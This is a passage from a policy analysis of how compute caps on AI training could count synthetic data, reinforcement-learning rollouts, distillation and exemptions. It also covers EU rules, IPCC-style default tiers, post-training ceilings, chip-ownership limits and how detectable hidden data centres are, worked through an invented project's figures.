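Using both formulas on the same item can expose an omission. If a developer assigns 2.8 million chip-hours to synthetic data but reports only 1 trillion tokens, the chips would have run at 8 percent utilization. That is low even for text generation, which tends to use chips less efficiently than training, so an auditor should ask what else the chips were used for. A developer who expects this question can understate the chip-hours too, but then needs a false explanation for the unreported ones.

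Rollouts raise the same problem. By the formulas, the 1 unit of rollouts in the example corresponds to 5 trillion tokens and the 0.6 units of updates to 1 trillion, so the updates used about a fifth of the generated tokens. An inspector who could see only the updates and assumed that the developer had used every rollout would estimate the rollouts at 0.2 units.

The value of N can also be disputed. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and Erben and colleagues count only those. If the teacher used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its 5 trillion tokens would take 0.4 units. An inspector therefore needs to know how many parameters the model uses for each token, as well as how many it has.

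The formula's multiplier of 6 may not be fixed either. Experimental models called BitNets store parameters in so few bits that the chips can replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the multiplier could fall as low as 0.16 for these models. They get this figure by dividing 6 by the method's energy saving, but a chip can use less electricity without performing fewer operations. If a cap adopted the lower figure, a BitNet with the invented model's parameters and tokens would count as 0.16 units instead of 6. Their other advice, to count the operations the chips actually perform, is safer.

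If a developer buys text from a provider that refuses to cooperate, the authority may not know how many tokens the provider generated or how many chips it used. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from context and the market price of compute, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset that nobody has recently sold. Suppose the invented developer paid $5.6 million for its text and an H100 rents for $2 an hour. The payment would cover 2.8 million chip-hours, or 4 units at 40 percent utilization. If half the price was the provider's profit, the true figure is 2 units, and if the provider sold at half its cost, the true figure is 8. A friendly provider could also agree to an artificially low price, so the authority has reason to use the market price of similar text when that price appears higher than the invoice.

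### Permitted error in the European Union

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models became enforceable in August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported, so a company's compute estimate can now have legal consequences there. The threshold for the strictest duties is 10^25 FLOP, the same as the cap in the example. Companies have to estimate their total before the large pre-training run begins and monitor it afterwards. A cap would also need an estimate before the run, since otherwise the authority would discover a violation only after the model existed.

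The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including text the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. The invented project therefore has a synthetic-data entry of 4 units. The Commission excludes experiments that contribute only through what people learned from them, and it excludes the training of a parent model used in distillation. (Technology's Legal Edge instead says that the original model's compute carries over to the distilled one.) The project's total is 11.66 units, which is above the threshold.

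Two exceptions would matter greatly if a cap adopted this rule. The Commission exempts failed experiments in generating synthetic data if the developer discards the results. The invented developer could divide its 5 trillion tokens into five batches, keep the best one and call the other four failed experiments, which would reduce its entry to 0.8 units. Distinguishing rejected samples from failed experiments is reasonable in principle, but the classification would often depend on how the developer described the work.

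The exemption for public data is also easy to exploit. The Commission made it because public synthetic text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. But a developer could generate text on its own chips, publish it and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. Some companies would be very reluctant to share the text with competitors, but one whose project would otherwise be illegal might accept that. Casper and colleagues, who also exempt open resources, suggest an exception for anything the developer itself released shortly before the project, for example within the previous six months.

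Under Erben and colleagues' test, the entry for the same work is zero because the data is reusable. They want to treat a company that generates its data the same way as one that buys it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Their study does not represent the Commission's position, and the two clearly disagree on this question.

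The Commission accepts any estimation method if the company documents its assumptions and the result is, in the company's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. If the invented developer reported 9 units, the true total of 11.66 would be within the margin, since 30 percent of 9 is 2.7. The company may not choose a figure it believes to be false. But if it makes several defensible assumptions that all happen to favour it, its figure can be 2.66 units too low, as in this example, and still meet the standard.

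The margin applies to the total, so a single entry can be wrong by a much larger proportion. In a report of 9 units, the developer might have stated pre-training and reinforcement learning exactly but reported only 1.34 units for synthetic data, a third of the real amount. An authority enforcing a cap should therefore set a margin for each entry, or at least for each entry that inspectors can't measure.

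Erben and colleagues propose reducing the error by having companies report two estimates, one based on hardware and one based on parameters and tokens. The regulator would then take the geometric mean, the square root of their product. (Their annex says harmonic mean, which makes little difference here.) This is sensible for sorting models into broad groups, but under a cap it would let a low estimate offset a high one. If the hardware formula gave 11.7 units and the token formula 8.4, a typical gap, the mean would be 9.9 and the project would be legal. The authority would do better to use the higher figure until the developer has explained the difference.

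They would also let a company skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20 percent of its training compute. They argue that current thresholds sort models by factors of ten, so mistaking 2 × 10^25 for 4 × 10^25 would not matter much. Errors of that size would matter under a cap, because regulators would have to decide individual cases near the limit. A developer that omitted the full 20 percent could use 12.5 units of compute under a cap of 10.

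### Charging a fixed share of pre-training

If the authority can't establish how many tokens a developer generated, it can count synthetic data generation and reinforcement learning as a fixed share of pre-training compute, which inspectors can measure. This requires no information about the synthetic data or rollouts, but the share is hard to choose. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as pre-training, and that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 20 percent. A drafter might add the two and round up to 50 percent.

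The invented project's estimated total would then be 9 units, 6 for pre-training and 3 for everything else, and the project would pass a cap of 10. Its true total, excluding experiments and the teacher, is 11.66. At a share of 100 percent, the estimate would be 12 and the project would correctly fail. But the higher share would also forbid the model of a developer that uses 6 units for pre-training and only 0.5 for everything else, a true total of 6.5.

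Other work comes to 94 percent of pre-training in the first project and 8 percent in the second, so no single share can be right for both. A cap applies to each model, so counting too much compute for one developer does not make up for counting too little for another. An average share would be fair to developers as a group, which might be enough for an authority that only wanted national totals.

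A known share also changes what developers do. Let r be the share, P the compute used for pre-training and K the cap. The project is legal if

(1 + r) × P ≤ K

This condition does not include the amount of synthetic data. With a cap of 10 units and a share of 50 percent, the rule limits only pre-training, to 6.67 units, and a developer may use as much compute as it likes for everything else. If the developer used all 6.67 units for pre-training and another 20 to generate synthetic data, which would take about 6,500 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the counted total would still be 10 units, while the real total would be 26.67.

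Developers who do little of the hidden work have a reason to do more, because the authority counts it against their allowance anyway. Pre-training also uses up more of the allowance relative to everything else, at 1.5 units for every unit done. If the authority raised the share, it would only tighten the limit on pre-training. At 100 percent, the limit would fall to 5 units, and doing more hidden work would still use up none of the allowance.

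One improvement is to treat the share as a minimum. If an audit, a whistleblower or a purchase invoice shows that the developer did more, the authority counts the larger amount against the cap. Exceeding the share then carries some risk, but only as much as the chance of being found out, so work above the minimum has the same problem as declarations.

The EU uses a fixed share for a different purpose. Under a European Commission guideline, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The share is a threshold for work the modifier can count rather than an estimate of uncounted work, so a company gains nothing by exceeding it.

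If the modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, and the original is in the strictest category, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP. Most models in that category used more than 10^25 FLOP, so this substitute is usually lower than the real threshold, which gives the modifier a reason to obtain the original figure. For example, a company modifying a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP could use about 1.7 × 10^25 before becoming responsible, but only 3.3 × 10^24 if it could not find out the original figure.

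### Who should bear the uncertainty

Greenhouse-gas accounting has dealt with missing measurements for decades. Under the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) 2006 *Guidelines for National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, countries calculate most emissions by multiplying an activity by an emission factor, much as the compute formulas multiply tokens by operations per token. Countries can choose among three tiers of method. For methane from cattle, Tier 1 multiplies the number of animals by a default figure from the guidelines. Tier 2 uses country-specific figures based on what the cattle weigh and eat. Tier 3 uses detailed models or direct measurements.

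A compute authority could arrange its methods in the same way:

| Tier | Greenhouse gases | Synthetic data under a compute cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activity × default factor | A fixed share of pre-training |
| 2 | Activity × country's own factor | 2 × N × D, with the developer's documented inputs |
| 3 | Detailed model or measurement | Re-run samples or signed records from the chips |

The IPCC asks countries to use the higher tiers for *key categories*, which by one of its tests are the largest sources that together make up 95 percent of the total. In the invented project's total of 11.66 units, pre-training, synthetic data and rollouts make up just over 94 percent, so the reinforcement-learning updates would also count as a key category. Only fine-tuning, at 0.06 units, could still be estimated with a default. This is a sensible way to save effort, but the authority would first need a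 rough idea of the hidden entries to know which are large.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to error. The IPCC wants inventories that neither overestimate nor underestimate emissions, as far as anyone can judge, so its defaults are meant to be typical values. If the default for synthetic data were a typical value, every developer above that value would prefer to stay on Tier 1. Under the Kyoto Protocol, when binding limits depended on the inventories, reviewers could replace a faulty or missing estimate with their own, and they had to err on the side that did not favour the country. A compute cap also sets a binding limit, which is a good reason to follow the Kyoto approach instead of the IPCC's neutral defaults.

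The authority could therefore set a high default and let developers lower it by proving that they did less. Suppose the default counts all other work as 150 percent of pre-training compute. The invented project's total then starts at 15 units. If the developer proves that the other work took 5.66 units, the total falls to 11.66, which is still over the cap. If the developer also uses 1.66 fewer units to generate synthetic data, and proves it, the total falls to 10 and the project is legal. Each unit below the default that the developer proves it didn't use lowers its total by one unit, whereas a fixed share gives it no such reward for using less.

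The default has to be high because developers will choose whether to offer proof. Suppose three developers each use 4 units for pre-training, and their other work uses an additional 20, 60 and 300 percent of that amount. With a default of 100 percent, the first two prove their lower figures, while the third offers no proof and is counted as using 8 units instead of its true total of 16. Any default above 150 percent would put the third developer over the cap of 10 units, but only a default of 300 percent would count the full 16. A developer who could prove nothing would be limited to 4 units of pre-training with a default of 150 percent, and to 2.5 units with a default of 300 percent.

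Parts of this approach already exist. If a company claims that a model above the EU threshold lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has to provide the evidence, and the duties still apply while the European Commission considers the claim. Erben and colleagues suggest a high default for mixed workloads, where a chip might run 16-bit training and 8-bit inference at once. The regulator would use the peak speed for the shortest number format, which may double the estimate. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems, making them liable for harm even without fault, unless they supply credible estimates that their compute is below a certain threshold. That threshold would be at most a tenth of his cap, so moderate errors in the estimates would not undermine the cap.

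Developers can fairly object that a high default punishes them for the weakness of the inspectors' tools. A company that did little hidden work might be unable to prove it, because it would have to show that the rest of its inference never contributed to the model. That is much harder than showing that a certain job took place. Few large developers could do it with today's methods, and for the rest the default would amount to a lower cap on pre-training. A state might also refuse to show its rivals the records it needs to claim a reduction. It could keep those records secret by accepting the default, but it would then have to train a smaller model.

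Small developers would have an easier time, because a chip inventory already sets an upper limit on how much computation their own machines could have done. The authority could count no more than that maximum, even if the default is higher, without asking for any logs.

Neither the company's inventory nor a large developer's chip records show whether it bought text from someone else. The authority could keep a separate, smaller default for purchases, which a developer could lower by opening its accounts and the sources of its training data to auditors. If the authority banned purchases, as AI Futures Project prefers, it would not need this second default, but it would still have to detect violations.

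## Leaving an item out of the count

A rule can also leave an item out, so that developers can do any amount of it without raising their total. A drafter might do this because inspectors can't check the item, because it adds little capability, or because the authority doesn't want to discourage it. The decision is hardest when inspectors can't check the item, because leaving it out means developers no longer gain by lying about it, but also gives them a legal way around the cap. In the invented project, leaving out synthetic data brings the total to 7.66 units, which makes the model legal, and the teacher model could generate ten times as much text without changing that total.

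Leaving out small items would save inspectors a lot of effort, because they wouldn't have to follow every short job. Fine-tuning, for example, makes up about half a percent of the project's 11.66 units. But capability doesn't rise in proportion to computation, so a drafter needs to know how much an item improves the model as well as how many operations it takes.

### Open resources and work that reduces risk

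Casper and colleagues exempt resources that others release openly, for two reasons. Records of how open models and datasets were made are often inconsistent, so a developer may not be able to find out how much computation went into them. These resources are also free for anyone to use, so a rule on new projects can't push capabilities below the level they already provide.

This exemption needs a safeguard against developers who publish half-finished work to avoid counting the compute used on it. Casper and colleagues count a developer's own releases from roughly the previous six months. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so partners can't avoid the count by passing a partly trained model back and forth as a free download.

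A developer could still get around a cap slowly. Suppose it trains a base model with 10 units of compute, publishes it, waits seven months and trains it with another 10. Each project is legal, but the resulting model has been trained with 20 units, and three more rounds would bring the total to 50. A competitor with no formal agreement could do the next round without waiting. The authority could prevent this by exempting only resources that were public before the cap took effect. The argument about a minimum level of capability is also strongest for those resources, because the authority can't take them back.

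The other exemption covers work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society. Casper and colleagues give the examples of removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests and testing it for dangers to national security. If this work counted toward the cap, a developer near the limit could cut it to make room for more pre-training. To claim the exemption, the developer must give auditors a rigorous justification showing that the work does not also make the model more capable.

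Testing is fairly easy to exempt because it doesn't change the model's parameters, but filtering is harder. Suppose the invented developer runs a model with 100 billion parameters over all 10 trillion tokens of the training data, which takes 2 units. If the filter removes only abuse material, the exemption applies. If it also removes badly written pages, the same 2 units improve the model being trained and should count. An auditor could look at a sample of the removed text to see which happened.

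Scher and colleagues would handle such cases by giving permission in advance. Their draft treaty lets the authority approve carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. Some of these could exceed the cap of 10^24 FLOP under supervision, although the United States or China could veto them. Advance permission suits a cap better than a justification in a later report, because the model would already exist by then.

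### How much capability uncounted work can add

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects evidence on four ways to gain capability without a larger counted training run: fine-tuning a model, having a model learn from an existing one, enlarging a smaller model, and using more compute at inference. Nearly all of the experiments date from before 2025, and many used models that are tiny by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for 2026 models.

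Pistillo and Villalobos would leave fine-tuning out until it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They derive this from results for Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They take a 2 percent drop in loss as the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. The compute needed for that drop, as a multiple of the original, is

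0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent more, which they round up. Their practical reason is that regulators couldn't follow every small job. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

This calculation only describes what happens when a developer does more of the same training. Post-training uses chosen tasks and can achieve much more with the same compute. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-high. It believes that OpenAI made o1-high by training GPT-4o further in reasoning, probably with less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest problems in MATH, a test based on mathematics competitions. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute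 for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and o1-high also uses more compute to produce each answer, so some of the gain came from inference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from early 2025, is a clearer case. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If Epoch AI is right about o1-high, a 15 percent exemption would have left out the training that made it so much better than GPT-4o.

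A percentage exemption also grows with the model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 15 percent is 1.5 × 10^25, which is more than the example's entire cap. In the invented project, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning updates come to 11 percent of pre-training, or 28 percent if rollouts are included. The 15 percent rule would therefore exempt all of the post-training or none of it, depending on whether rollouts count.

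Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that learning from an existing model reduces compute by up to a factor of ten, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2023 distillation experiment, the best student models matched ordinarily trained models with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI reports a much larger saving for DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities while using about 3 percent of the compute. Some of the other examples compare the sizes of the two models rather than their compute. In a 2022 study of reinforcement learning, reusing an older model saved a factor of 10 to 15 when the new model only had to match it, but a factor of 2 to 5 when the new model had to surpass it. The saving on surpassing an old model matters more for a cap meant to stop progress, because the old model already exists.

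A developer can also add untrained parameters to a trained model and continue training. Experiments from 2022 to 2024 found that this saved 20 to 76 percent of the compute, with the highest figure from an image-recognition model. In one experiment that saved about half, training the small starting model took only 1 percent of the total. Counting the small model would therefore barely reduce the saving. The saving comes from a more efficient method, and even the broadest count of FLOP wouldn't capture it.

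Of the items a count might leave out, extra inference can replace the most training compute. For example, a user can have a finished model write many answers to a question and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times as much inference per request can make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much inference can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

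A 1,000-token answer from the invented model takes about half a second on one H100 at 40 percent utilization, so a thousand times as much inference would take more than eight minutes. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that this may be too expensive for a company to offer widely, but someone planning a single cyberattack could easily afford it. Pistillo and Villalobos would add unusually heavy inference to a model's training total. This addition would come too late under a cap, because the authority has to decide before training and users choose how much inference to buy afterwards.

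The table applies these savings to a model that uses the example's full allowance of 10 units. The last column gives the compute a developer would need to reach the same performance without the technique.

| Uncounted advantage | Reported saving | Equivalent compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarging a smaller model | 20 to 76 percent | 12.5 to 42 |
| Distillation in the 2023 experiment | 60 percent | 25 |
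| Learning from an existing model, upper estimate | Factor of 10 | 100 |
| 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Factor of about 100 | About 1,000 |

These savings can't safely be multiplied together, because some may overlap and Epoch AI says that researchers understand little about how different uses of compute interact. The table omits reasoning training because nobody has a reliable way to convert a higher test score into FLOP. Even the lower figures are large enough to matter, since a developer who gains a factor of 2.5 from uncounted work effectively raises a cap of 10 to 25.

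### A separate ceiling

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar choice in 1963. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but, as Scher and colleagues note, it left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground, so the treaty did more to reduce radioactive fallout than to stop them from developing new weapons. In 1974, they agreed to a separate limit of 150 kilotons per underground test. A compute cap is supposed to stop development, so a similar omission would defeat more of its purpose.

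In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the general cap, mainly concerns models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published many of them. A treaty can't stop people from running those models, but it could limit further training. The draft treats any training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training, so a developer can't escape the lower ceiling by calling the work pre-training.

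This ceiling would have stopped some important projects. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement learning with a fifth of that compute would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the limit. The ceiling would still allow the methods that use the least compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method called UL2R that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP to pre-train, 1 percent is 10^23 FLOP, just within the ceiling.

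A separate ceiling limits an item, but the item must still be measured. If the example had a ceiling in the same proportion, the hypothetical developer could use 1 unit for post-training. Its fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning updates take only 0.66 units, but rollouts bring the total to 1.66, which exceeds the ceiling. The drafter would also have to specify that compute from successive runs on one model is added together. Otherwise a developer could carry out several runs just below the ceiling, though inspectors would see this because they must approve each run.

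California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained a similar second threshold. It would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a model above 10^26 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the same fine-tuning would apparently not have counted if the original model was below 10^26. A developer could have started with a model just under 10^26 and fine-tuned it well past that threshold. A second ceiling therefore has to apply to every starting model, including those that were legal under the first.

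### A list of approved techniques

Scher and colleagues don't count the computation used to generate data, but their draft restricts the methods for generating it. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a list that the authority maintains, including network designs, training algorithms, and methods of data selection and data generation. Before such a run starts, inspectors from the United States and China would check the training code against the list, and both would have to approve the run in writing.

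A list, like a ban on buying AI-generated text, requires inspectors to know only whether a developer did something, not how much. An authority that wanted to prevent distillation from models above the cap could keep that practice off the list. The invented project would then be illegal whether generating the teacher's text took 4 units of compute or 0.4. Inspectors would still have to discover that the teacher wrote the text, and a developer who had bought it could claim that people wrote it.

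The list can also restrict efficient methods that a FLOP count misses, such as enlarging a small model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Under a simple cap, developers could use a comparable invention at once to train far better models within the same limit. Under the list, they would need permission for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

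Approving a technique does not limit how much it is used, however. If the authority approved synthetic data without conditions, developers could use any amount of compute to generate it. The authority could approve only text from models below the cap, which would rule out the invented teacher. It could also limit the share of synthetic text in the training data, but that limit would not cover text that developers generate and throw away.

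Companies would probably resist the list more strongly than a cap, because a rival state's inspectors would read their training code and an international body would decide which ideas they could use. The United States and China could each veto a change, so a harmless technique might stay off the list for political reasons. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they want to restrict AI research as well as the size of training runs. A full list would be excessive for a government that wanted only to limit size, but a short list of prohibited ways to generate data might be worthwhile.

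### A limit on chips owned

A limit on how many chips a developer may own applies whether the chips are used for synthetic data, experiments or customer service, and inspectors can check it with an inventory. In August 2025, the chairman of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed that American export policy limit China's total computing power in a similar way, as well as the quality of the AI chips that American companies may sell there.

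A chip limit would have to be very low to enforce a training cap by itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, two of which strictly limit processing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second (about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s). At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, more than twelve times the example's cap. Keeping a developer below 10^25 FLOP a year would require a limit of about 800 H100s. A company with 20,000 chips would have to give up 96 percent of them, even if it used nearly all of them to serve customers.

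Who owns chips is also a poor guide to who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing capacity that leading developers use from the capacity they own, because some of them mainly rent from cloud companies. A limit on ownership would restrict the cloud companies but not their tenants, while a limit on use would require records of who rented which chips and for how long. An ownership limit would also need to define "own". Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally, without strict legal or financial criteria, according to the *FAQ* on its chip-ownership data. That is good enough for a public estimate, but a company at its legal limit would have good reason to put additional chips in a subsidiary's name.

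Scher and colleagues use a chip limit more narrowly, to decide which chips need monitoring. Any connected group with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval, and two years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. The authority could therefore ignore smaller groups of chips, provided nobody secretly connects them.

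### A lower cap

If uncounted work makes each counted FLOP more valuable, the authority can lower the cap to compensate. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest dividing reporting thresholds by the likely compute saving, which is a factor of ten for models that learned from existing ones and two to five for models that a developer enlarged. These reductions apply only to models made with those techniques, so the authority would still have to find out which techniques each developer used.

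A lower cap for everyone avoids that question but treats some developers unfairly. Cutting the example's cap from 10 units to 1 would forbid the invented student, but it would also forbid a model that took 6 units to train on human-written text without a teacher. Like a fixed share added to pre-training, a lower cap also puts no limit on the uncounted work.

Violations would also be harder to detect, because breaking a lower cap takes fewer chips. The table gives the size of a hidden facility that could reach each cap in 90 days at 40 percent utilization, assuming about 1 kilowatt per chip, including power for the rest of the server.

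| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 33 |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 3.3 |
| 10^24 | 325 | 0.3 |
| 10^23 | 33 | 0.03 |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Of the four caps in the table, only 10^26 FLOP would require a facility above that size. A facility with just under 10,000 H100s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month and 10^24 in three days.

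The clearest sign of a data centre from above is its cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s may cover only about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large chillers or a row of cooling towers, which few ordinary buildings of that size have. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets. With 100, the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

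The figure of 10 megawatts comes from a single public analysis, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to locate the limit exactly, and intelligence agencies may do better with methods they don't publish. Scher and colleagues similarly expect that authorities could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but are unsure about 1,000 and think it may become quite difficult below 100.

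Electricity records would be less useful for finding small facilities because there are more innocent facilities to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Many other businesses also draw steady power around the clock, including cold-storage warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. A state hiding a facility could also generate its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if deliberately concealed.

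Researchers can also use sales records to trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million unaccounted for. Violating the 10^25 cap over 90 days would take about a third of one percent of that million. If the authority tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock could at least not grow. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such tracking, and the monitoring of known facilities, to hold up better as the cap falls than the search for hidden facilities.

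Much of the research on verification also assumes large projects. Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Exceeding a 10^24 cap with 325 chips would be too small a violation for the methods they examine, even if the chips were in a known building.

The separate ceiling on post-training has the same drawback, since it is in effect a lower cap for one kind of work. The 16 H100s that need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^23 in 73 days. People could therefore break the post-training ceiling in that time with a group of chips small enough to stay outside monitored facilities, provided the model fit in the chips' 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Scher and colleagues accept that the authority may have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips, for instance to 8 H100-equivalents, but those would still reach 10^23 FLOP in less than five months.

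## Choosing a treatment for each item

Measurement, declarations, formulas and exemptions each suit some kinds of computation and fail for others, so a drafter has to match them to the items in the ledger. The procedure here is a synthesis of the evidence on all four, and none of the published proposals sets it out in this form. A drafter would ask five questions about each item:

1. How much capability could the item add if developers did as much of it as they liked?
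2. Can inspectors confirm how much computation it took?
3. Can they confirm what the computation was for?
4. Would a false entry contradict a record that the developer doesn't control?
5. How large is the likely error compared with the project's distance from the cap?

The first question is whether an item adds capability, because an item that adds none doesn't need an entry. The answer has to allow for growth, since developers will do more of whatever isn't counted. Fine-tuning takes only 0.06 × 10^24 FLOP in the invented project, but leaving it out would encourage fine-tuning runs a hundred times larger. Recalculating intermediate results to save memory adds no capability however often the chips repeat it, so a drafter can leave it out if inspectors can recognise it in the samples they re-run.

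If inspectors can confirm both the quantity and the purpose of an item, they should measure it. If they can confirm only the quantity, the drafter can set a limit that doesn't depend on purpose, such as a ceiling on everything a company does, or count the item at a high default that the developer may lower with proof. If inspectors can confirm neither, the drafter should accept a declaration only when a lie would conflict with bank records, customers' bills or another company's logs. For anything that remains, a ban is usually better than a count, because inspectors then only need to find out whether the developer did the work.

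An error in a declared figure matters only if it could hide a violation of the cap. Suppose the cap is 10 units, a project's measured items come to 5, and the developer declares 1 unit of rollouts. If the true figure were three times as high, the total would be 8 units, still under the cap, so the authority can accept the declaration. If the measured items came to 8 units, the same error would hide a total of 11. An authority could therefore begin every review by adding up the highest plausible figure for each item, then investigate only the projects whose totals exceed the cap.

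| Item | Recommended treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Measure | It adds a lot of capability, and inspectors can confirm its size by re-running samples |
| Fine-tuning | Accept a declaration of up to 0.1 units per model, and measure anything above that | Short jobs are hard to find, but an error this small rarely changes a verdict |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | Measure | Saved copies of the model show how much training took place |
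| Rollouts | Formula with a high default | They look like customer service, but the measured updates give a starting point |
| Synthetic data the developer generates | Formula covering all the text generated, with a high default for missing records | Developers can expand it easily, and sensors can't show its purpose |
| Synthetic data the developer buys | Ban it, or require matching declarations from buyer and seller | The developer's own chips leave no trace of it |
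| Discarded experiments | Leave out of the model's total, but limit them for the whole company | Inspectors can see the training but not which model benefited |
| Training the teacher | Leave out of the total, and decide separately whether to ban teachers above the cap | Counting it in full amounts to a ban, and old records are hard to check |
| Work that only reduces risk | Leave out, with permission in advance | Counting it would discourage it |

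The allowance for fine-tuning is 1 percent of the example's cap, though a similar figure would also work. It has to cover all of a model's fine-tuning combined. Otherwise, a developer could declare a hundred separate jobs of 0.1 units each.

For rollouts, the authority could assume that the model generated ten tokens for every token it learned from. The hypothetical developer's updates used 1 trillion tokens, so the default count would be 10 trillion generated tokens, or 2 units. The developer could lower this to the true figure of 1 unit by providing its records.

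The company-wide limit on experiments borrows from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, in which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models. They point out that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and that capability also depends on the computing power used to run them. Their argument fits discarded experiments well, because regulators can limit all the training that a company doesn't assign to a declared model without working out which model benefited. If the limit were 5 units a year, the invented developer's 3 units would fit within it. Companies under common ownership would have to share one limit, or a developer could set up a subsidiary for each batch of experiments.

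Leaving out the teacher's training is the most debatable choice in the table. The teacher's text is useful in large part because of the 36 units used to train it, and a rule that ignores them lets models trained before the cap improve every model trained after it. But counting all 36 toward each student would in effect ban learning from models above the cap, and a direct ban would require less evidence. Whether to impose one is a political decision about how much of the existing models' advantage the authority will let later models inherit.

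### Three rules applied to the invented project

Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the invented project is legal or illegal depending on the rule:

| Rule | Total (FLOP) | Verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured updates only | 6.66 × 10^24 | Permitted | Undetected training of more than 3.34 × 10^24, or a cap below the total |
| Full declaration | 5.07 × 10^25 | Prohibited if the developer is honest | Undetected omissions of at least 4.07 × 10^25 |
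| Mixed: measured updates, with rollouts and data generation by formula | 1.17 × 10^25 | Prohibited | An error of more than a third in the formula items, in the developer's favour |

If only measured updates count, the project is 3.34 units below the cap, so inspectors would have to underestimate the training by a third to miss a violation. Undeclared training is a bigger danger. Suppose the developer works in the data centre with 20,000 H100s, where inspectors confirm 95 percent of the chip-hours over 90 days. At 40 percent utilization, the developer could use the remaining chip-hours to hide about 3.1 units of training, which would bring the total to about 9.7 and leave the project legal. At peak speed, the developer could hide 7.7 units, which would bring the total to 14.4. The finding that the project is legal therefore holds up against ordinary errors but not in the worst case. The authority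 also learns little about the model's capability from this count, because it leaves out data generation.

Under full declaration, the project exceeds the cap by a factor of five, so an honest mistake is unlikely to bring it under the cap. A dishonest developer has to remove at least 40.66 units from the count. Claiming that people wrote the teacher's text removes 40 units, covering both the teacher's training and the synthetic data, and leaves 10.66. The developer then has to hide another 0.66 units of experiments or rollouts. An auditor has two chances to catch the violation, because exposing either lie puts the count back over the cap. But the lie about the text may leave few traces if the developer bought the text from a provider beyond the authority's reach.

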